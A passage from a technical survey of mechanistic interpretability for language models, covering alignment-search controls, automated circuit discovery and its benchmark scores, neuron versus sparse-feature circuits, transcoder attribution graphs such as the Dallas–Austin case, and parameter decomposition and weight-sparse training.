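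Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps control it, tighten the criteria until fewer candidates pass, or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Two explanations can both be true if they describe the network at different levels of detail. They excluded this harmless case from their experiments by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying the network.

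Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on how the researcher will use it. If two explanations of the refused birthday cards make the same predictions for every card the model will see, either is good enough for forecasting refusals. But an engineer who wants to fix the refusals needs an experiment that distinguishes between them.

### Checks on a claimed match

The easiest control is to repeat the whole search, including training the map, on a network with random weights. Tests of sparse autoencoders against partly random dictionaries use the same idea. Makelov and colleagues replaced only the weights of their MLP block with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original, which is good evidence that the block had not learned the position signal. A researcher can also keep the trained network and assign arbitrary answers to the inputs. CausalGym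 subtracts the score on such a control task from the real score. After this correction, alignment search did better than whole-vector patching on the median task at only two of nine model sizes.

Patching the whole site checks whether the network itself produces the effect there. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and choose the larger contribution.
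2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above 1, do not count the excess as evidence about the site.
3. If the whole site has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. All this takes at most five patched runs for each test pair.

The check can miss a misleading direction. In the three-neuron network, patching all the hidden neurons changes the output from 1 to 5, just as the misleading direction does, so the ratio is 1. Removing the disconnected part of the direction exposes the problem, because only neuron 2 is left and patching it does nothing. Researchers can do the same in an MLP block by removing the part of the direction that the block's second matrix maps to zero. Whole-site patching is also a poor reference when the hypothesis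 is that one variable should change and others should stay the same. In the addition example, it would copy the whole second sum instead of only the carry.

Test inputs should differ from the training inputs in the ways that the claim covers. Testing with new names exposed the non-linear maps, but the MLP direction of Makelov and colleagues had its 46.7% effect even on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess usually persisted on new prompts about cities, but often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction. A direction can therefore generalise well and still work through a route that the network does not normally use.

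It also helps to limit the map before seeing any scores, and then report results for single neurons, linear maps and any more flexible maps side by side. If only the most flexible map succeeds, the result needs much stronger support from tests on untrained networks and new inputs. The training objective also needs a limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the effect of patching the whole site as the training target, most of the excess disappeared.

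Finally, a researcher can give a rival algorithm the same map, training data and amount of computing. If both algorithms reach the same accuracy, the researcher then needs to find a swap for which they predict different answers.

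## Tracing how parts combine into a circuit

Researchers look for circuits to find out where a neuron or a subspace gets its information and what later parts of the network do with it. Showing that the neuron or subspace affects a behaviour does not establish either. In Pythia-1B, for example, the agreement head in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the position before the verb. A circuit would also include the neurons that detect the number and the ones that turn it into a preference for "is" or "are".

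### From a behaviour to a circuit

A circuit's connections can skip layers. Every block reads from the shared residual stream, so a head in layer 2 can pass information straight to an MLP block in layer 9. To test that connection alone, a researcher changes the head's contribution to that block's input and leaves it unchanged for every other block.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out a workflow that several earlier teams had followed. With scoring and pruning as separate steps, and a final test, it runs as follows:

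1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and an output measure m.
2. Choose the kind of node. It can be coarse, such as heads and MLP blocks, or fine, such as neurons, learned features or pieces of the weight matrices. The researcher can also count the same unit at each position in the text as a separate node.
3. Score the nodes or the connections between them, either by patching each one or by estimating its effect from gradients.
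4. Prune the graph by removing whatever scores low.
5. Test the remainder by ablating everything else, preferably on new prompts.

Researchers must then work out what each part of the circuit does. The choice of node limits how precise the answer can be. A circuit made of whole heads would include all 256 dimensions of the agreement head's output, although only one direction of that output has much effect on agreement.

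### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

*Faithfulness* has a narrower meaning for circuits than it has for units in general. It is the share of the behaviour that survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Completeness is the share that survives when the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives these formulas:

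faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the output measure for the full model, m(C) is its value when only the circuit's nodes work normally, m(M∖C) is its value when only the other nodes do, and m(∅) is its value with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

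Suppose m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after a plural subject, and that m is 4.5 in the full model and 0.5 with every node ablated. If m is 4.1 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, so the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour. If m is 1.3 with only the rest of the model working, completeness is (1.3 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the rest of the model can produce 20% of the behaviour without the circuit.

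Redundancy is the main reason to measure both faithfulness and completeness. In the earlier example of two neurons with a capped sum, a circuit containing only one of the neurons has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible result, because the other neuron produces the same output when the first is ablated.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit omits parts of the model that push towards the wrong answer. Like every indirect effect, both scores depend on the values that replace the ablated nodes.

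### Early circuits and automated discovery

The best-known early circuit explains how GPT-2 Small chooses between Mary and John in the task about two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this choice to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality (whether every part is needed). The results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

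Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it tries removing each incoming connection in turn by replacing the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays out for the rest of the search.

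"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests the ACDC algorithm on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the connections covered all five types of component in their circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. ACDC did badly on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, but recovered their circuits perfectly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts. In one case, the result also depended on the order in which ACDC tested connections. This can happen when two connections carry the same information. Removing the first makes no difference, so ACDC drops it and then has to keep the second. The resulting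 circuit is faithful but incomplete, and testing the two in the opposite order would have kept the other connection.

### The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Circuits of different sizes are hard to compare, since a larger circuit can score higher just by including more of the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues therefore used each method in their benchmark to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plotted faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and is higher when a method finds the parts that help the model answer correctly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and is lower when a method's circuits match the full model, including the parts that hurt its performance.

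The table gives the distance for several methods, so lower is better. Every test replaced nodes or connections outside the circuit with their values on counterfactual prompts.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 Small | Two names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
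| Connections, scored by gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Connections, scored by integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Nodes, scored by gradients | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Nodes, scored by integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Connections, scored by vector similarity without intervention | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

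Circuits pruned by node did much worse than circuits pruned by connection, and the way the benchmark counts size explains much of the gap. When a circuit includes a node, the benchmark counts all of that node's outgoing connections. An early head in GPT-2 Small can feed more than 140 later heads and blocks, even if only three of those connections matter to the task. In a graph with 32,000 connections, the smallest circuit may contain only 32, so that head would not fit, whereas a method that selects connections can keep the three that matter.

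The result therefore shows only that keeping everything a head sends out is wasteful, not that heads and blocks are bad units. In some cases, node circuits also scored high on the other measure. On the colour questions, Arad and colleagues list a performance ratio of 1.87 for Llama 3.1 with nodes scored by integrated gradients, compared with 1.05 for the corresponding connection method. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the model did, so they were poor descriptions of the model.

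Patching every connection exactly was not always best either. It had the lowest distance for GPT-2 on the two names, at 0.02, but its distance for Qwen 2.5 was 0.49. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, so its results may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

In the 2025 shared task, three teams entered this track with eight methods. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from several methods, which raised GPT-2's performance ratio on the two names from 1.85 with integrated gradients on the inputs to 2.43. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some connections helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, so they resampled the prompts and removed connections whose scores changed sign. Their method roughly matched the best distances in most settings,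 but on the colour questions with Llama 3.1 its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain gradients. A third method, which scored whole paths from input to output, reached a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 on the two names but 0.57 for Qwen 2.5.

A low distance is weak evidence that the small circuits people can hope to read are faithful. Circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the measure, and those with less than 2% account for about a fiftieth. A method could score 0 for faithfulness at every size up to 2% of the connections, then 1 from 5% upwards, and still have a distance below 0.04.

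Small circuits can give much worse results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections, selected by gradients. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A negative score means that the circuit did worse than the model with everything ablated. A circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.18 on its own kind of sentence and −0.18 on those with three people. Both circuits did poorly even on the kind of sentence they were found on, so failure to generalise only partly explains the low scores, but adding one name can still change the result substantially.

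### Features and neurons on subject–verb agreement

Heads and blocks usually have several functions, so researchers have also built circuits from finer units. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features from sparse autoencoders. They treated each active feature as a node and added an error node for whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that together the nodes reproduce the original activation exactly. They then used gradients to estimate each node's indirect effect and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

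They tried this on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using four kinds of sentence for subject–verb agreement. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When they used neurons as nodes instead, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of the performance. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, but with neurons they had to ablate hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

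Marks and colleagues recognised that this comparison favoured features by counting each error node, which is a whole vector, as a single node. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely, though removing those from attention and MLP blocks did less damage. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features often respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words.

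The circuits suggested a mechanism for matching verbs to subjects. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", both models had features that detected the number of the main subject and promoted matching verbs. Other features detected the end of the clause "that the teacher sees", where the number information had to reappear. Gemma also had features that tracked a noun phrase's number until the phrase ended. But to keep these circuits readable, the team cut them to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each then had a faithfulness of only 0.21, much lower than that of the larger circuits behind the main result.

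Arora and colleagues overturned the conclusion about neurons by changing what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues had counted any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinear function had acted on it, and for MLP blocks they had used the output of the second matrix. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before that matrix, where the nonlinear function gives the axes a special status.

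The second matrix spreads each neuron's effect over many coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, one active neuron inside an MLP block adds a vector of 4,096 mostly nonzero numbers to the residual stream. If that neuron helps with agreement, a circuit of neurons inside the block needs one node to include it, while a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands. This may explain the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier, which Arora and colleagues measured on the same four kinds of sentence. The top-scoring output coordinates were also nearly all in the last two layers, while the neurons inside the blocks were spread more evenly through the model.

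With integrated gradients, circuits built from those neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits built from autoencoder features. The second change, from integrated gradients to RelP, closed the gap. RelP freezes the attention weights, among other things, but it handles Llama's MLP blocks differently. Each neuron's activation there is the product of two numbers, both computed from the block's input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which counts the activation twice. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that scores are not inflated every time a path passes through an MLP block.

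With RelP, the set of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped autoencoders trained on MLP outputs only slightly, and didn't help those trained on the residual stream. Part of the gap between neurons and autoencoders in earlier work therefore came from an attribution method that worked poorly for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Arora and colleagues again found that neurons inside MLP blocks gave far smaller circuits than the blocks' outputs and came close to autoencoder features.

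Marks and colleagues had measured their chosen neurons correctly, but the result did not apply to neurons inside MLP blocks. The 200 neurons are also not the whole mechanism, because the test ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working. The connections between them are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many to follow on a diagram.

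Some of the neurons have plausible roles. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be". But the automatic description of another high-scoring neuron is about chemical production, which does not explain why that neuron matters for agreement.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Connections between autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP block, because one feature's effect on another depends on thousands of neurons and on whatever else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the block. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder learns to produce an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder learns to rebuild activations. Both use a sparse dictionary of features.

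Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version that Anthropic uses, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ⁻ˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k from 1 to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature activations there, and ŷˡ is the estimate of the MLP block's output. Features in layer k write to layer l through the matrix W_decᵏ⁻ˡ (the superscript is a label, not a subtraction). Training reduces the error in ŷˡ across all layers, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

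Replacing every MLP block with these estimates gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees half the time is a poor substitute, so the team makes a more exact version for each prompt they study:

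1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They add an error term to each estimate, equal to the difference between the MLP block's real output and ŷˡ.
3. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run.

The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

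Freezing these values also makes the connections linear. A source feature s with activation aₛ contributes aₛwₛₜ to a target feature t, where wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. Suppose one source has activation 2 and weight 0.5, another has activation 3 and weight −0.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The target's value before its threshold is then 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. An attribution graph shows all such contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted word.

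Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections. An algorithm removes those that have little influence on the prediction, whether directly or indirectly. The usual setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, and call this score completeness. A higher score is better, and calculating it doesn't involve ablating the circuit. On one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

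Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. For an analogy that should end in "Denmark", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features about Copenhagen, one activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model strengthens the Copenhagen signal step by step.

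Anthropic's method has spread to open models. The company announced a library for making the graphs in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that it supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3 4B with a separate transcoder for each layer, though human experts still draw the final circuit from the pruned graph.

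### How faithful attribution graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first, so the graphs are useful for deciding what to test. The local replacement model was less reliable as a whole. One layer after a change, its response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's, but the errors grew over later layers. The size of the response was especially inaccurate, and larger dictionaries made this worse.

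The tests in their case studies were also rather easy to pass. The team usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They kept attention frozen during these tests too, so they could not detect effects that depend on a change in attention.

Freezing attention can hide the most important step. When a prompt has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". Similarly, a graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model copied the letter B from the right answer, but not how it identified that answer as right. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen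 and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

Error terms cause a different problem, because they have no incoming connections. When a request for malicious code used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what made the model refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but they need to suspect the mechanism first.

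It is also unclear how much of a transcoder's accuracy comes from learning new units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. One test compares how an MLP block and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. In late layers, the transcoders' responses had a cosine similarity to the block's that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of sparse sets of the model's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' similarity came from features that closely resembled single neurons. The test covers only small input changes, but it suggests that many learned features are copies of neurons.

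Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons and found that features gave better graphs, but for this comparison they set every neuron below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should also have included a graph traced through the unaltered neurons.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin in two models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have reached that answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

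The attribution graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then tested the steps in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

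The best evidence came when the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the only route went directly from Dallas to Austin, so it shows that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. The experiment does not measure how much each route contributes to the normal answer.

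Arora and colleagues rewrote the same question for a chat model and studied it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, tracing with RelP selected 257. They then chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states.

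| | Transcoder features, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training needed | A transcoder with 30 million features | None to find the neurons, though their descriptions came from a separate system |
| Missing from the MLP account | Whatever the error terms contain | Nothing in the full set of neurons, but most of it in the chosen 23 |
| Attention | Held fixed, so not explained | Held fixed, so not explained |
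| Human choices | Labelling features and grouping them | Choosing 23 of 257 neurons and grouping them |
| Most informative test | Swapping Texas for California gives "Sacramento" | Scaling one neuron across 50 similar questions |

In the last of these tests, Arora and colleagues varied the activation of the highest-scoring neuron in the group for saying a capital. On most of the 50 questions, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is some evidence that the neuron circuit applies beyond a single prompt, and it supports a separate step from state to capital.

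The agreement between the two diagrams is weaker evidence than it looks. The graph for Haiku already existed when Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their descriptions, so they were likely to find groups like those Lindsey and colleagues had described. The descriptions also fit the group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and a neuron in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The interventions are better evidence because the model's answer could have contradicted the labels, as it arguably did for "state". But they do not show what the other 234 neurons contribute.

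Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that they selected their examples. They say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

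## Taking units from the weights, or training models to have readable units

Neurons, subspaces and autoencoder features all describe activations, which show what a network represents on a given input. The weights stay the same on every input and determine how the network turns one activation vector into the next. Transcoders are trained to imitate this computation. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcoder's wider layer can compute things the original MLP block could not, so it may reach the same output in a different way. A transcoder also gives researchers little help in deciding which weights to change.

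Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a trained model into simpler parts. Researchers at OpenAI instead trained new models with so few connections that people can follow some of them one by one.

### Writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector x into the output Wx. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

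W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent c has a read direction v_c and a write direction u_c. It computes a single number, v_c · x, multiplies u_c by it, and adds the result to the output.

In the two-neuron space used earlier, suppose one subcomponent reads concept A along (0.6, 0.8) and writes to (1, 1), while another reads concept B along (0.8, −0.6) and writes to (1, −1). Their sum is a matrix with rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). Every entry mixes the two subcomponents, so nobody could find them by reading the weights one at a time. When only A is present, the matrix outputs (1, 1). The B subcomponent reads 0 on that input, so removing it doesn't change the output.

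A matrix can be a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them by training the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

1. The parts must add up to the original weights. The remainder, Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ, counts as one more part, so the total is exact. A loss L_Δ = ‖Δ‖² keeps the remainder small.
2. Few parts should matter on any one input. A second network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent, at each token, a causal importance g between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed). The loss L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, where p is a positive constant.
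3. The parts that don't matter must be removable in any combination. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1, and the loss is L_output = D(original output, output with masked weights). D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of output probabilities are identical.
4. Each part should be simple. Besides limiting every part to rank one, the method penalises frequent use. L_frequency is the sum of gᵖ × log₂(1 + n_c), averaged over tokens, where n_c is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent across the batch.

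The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose two subcomponents add 4 and −4 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important. Without this requirement, a decomposition could contain a separate part for every training text and mark only that part as important for that text. It would reproduce every output without revealing anything about the model. Testing every combination of masks is infeasible, so training uses random masks as well as adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

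The fourth requirement stops unrelated rules from merging. If two subcomponents have the same write direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix. Say that each matters on 100 different tokens in a batch, with an importance of 1. The importance loss adds up to 200 whether they merge or not. The frequency loss adds up to 200 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, if they stay separate, and to 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, if they merge. The full objective is a weighted sum:

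L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

Parameter decomposition dates from early 2025, when Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a full set of weights for the network, so it took as much memory as the model. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition used rank-one matrices as parts instead, with random masks and a network to predict each part's importance. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), added adversarial masks and a frequency penalty.

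### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

They tested the decomposition by keeping different parts of the weights and measuring the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when it predicts the next token better. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

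| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is substantial, because the model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter collectively, which is also why keeping random amounts of them gives a lower loss than removing them all.

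Adversarial masks do far more harm. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging mask, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gave 67.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible, but they do not know how much robustness an explanation needs. They don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many parts that hardly matter.

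### Comparison with transcoders

The team replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Predictions worsened less with VPD's subcomponents than with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting. However, VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to match activations layer by layer. When the team trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared. It still did better than transcoders on tests that differed from its training objective.

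A clearer advantage of VPD is that the number of units it uses depends little on the size of the dictionary, which changes the units that autoencoders and transcoders find. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, VPD always used between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. VPD tends not to split units because its masks can switch unimportant parts back on. If it divided one rule into ten near-copies and marked only one as important, the masks would switch some of the other nine back on and make the output too large. The stable number means that researchers don't have to set the number of units arbitrarily, but it does not by itself prove that the same units appear each time.

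### Attention rules that span several heads

Decomposing the weights also gives a way to explain attention, which standard attribution graphs hold fixed. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends more where the two match. If both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the matching score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (v_c · x)(u_c · u′_d)(v′_d · x′)

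Here x and x′ are the activations at the current and earlier tokens. The index c runs over the query subcomponents, and d runs over the key subcomponents, whose directions are marked with a prime. The formula leaves out a rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens.

One such pair in the model's second layer makes it attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Researchers would normally credit this behaviour to a single "previous-token head", and one head does show it most strongly, but someone who took the head as the unit would have missed that the rule runs across heads. They might also have confused it with other rules in the same head. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", but often picks an unrelated "it" from a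 previous sentence.

### A six-part circuit that misses most of the computation

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In one search, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction with the rest switched off. They found six, which form two routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

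The six subcomponents look like a complete explanation only while the other subcomponents are off. When an adversary could turn the others partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that lead to other words. The main search, which used adversarial masks, kept 150 subcomponents, and even then an adversary could lower the probability to 0.443.

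Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, since researchers usually test them by ablating everything else in one fixed way. This fits the finding that small circuits can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. But the figure of 150 may be too high if some of those parts are needed only for combinations of masks that never matter in practice.

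The team did not try to explain all 150. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a prompt, but not the full function connecting them, so nobody could compute the answer from a graph alone. Some subcomponents are also polysemantic. For example, one on the princess route responds to both female names and scientific text.

Subcomponents offer a direct way to edit the weights. The team took a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model completed them as surprised faces. But they chose an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The decomposition may be more useful when there are few labelled examples.

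### Cheaper ways to factor the weights

VPD's units are harder to describe than a plain sum of matrices because of the causal importance network. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines a component's contribution as g × (v · x) and treats the read direction, the write direction and the rule for g as one mechanism. The two directions alone are not enough to tell when the component matters.

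Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid this extra network. They approximate a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, W ≈ AB, so that each unit reads from and writes to few coordinates. They fit A and B by minimising the error in the matrix's output on sample text while capping the number of nonzero entries. For one MLP matrix, the method matched the predictive accuracy of transcoders and VPD with less than 1% of the data they used. They applied it to models with up to 27 billion parameters.

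Its circuits also had fewer connections than those of transcoders or a modified VPD. This comparison favours a method designed to limit connections, and it leaves out the original VPD, which could not match the others' accuracy when replacing a single matrix.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small was harder. Small errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, but this optimised the model to predict text rather than to match the original GPT-2, so the result may compute its predictions differently. Yan and colleagues also found that closeness to the original weights poorly predicts behaviour. With three-quarters of the entries removed, factors fitted without sample text were closer to the original matrix than those fitted with it (an error of 0.37 against 0.42), but the model predicted text less well with them.

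### Training a model with few connections

A researcher who controls a model's training can try to make its weights readable from the start instead of untangling them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and reduced the number of entries kept over roughly the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about 1 in 4 at each node location.

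Because each neuron has so few connections, it can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Training therefore favours keeping each concept in one place. The residual stream's axes, which are nearly arbitrary in an ordinary model, become meaningful units.

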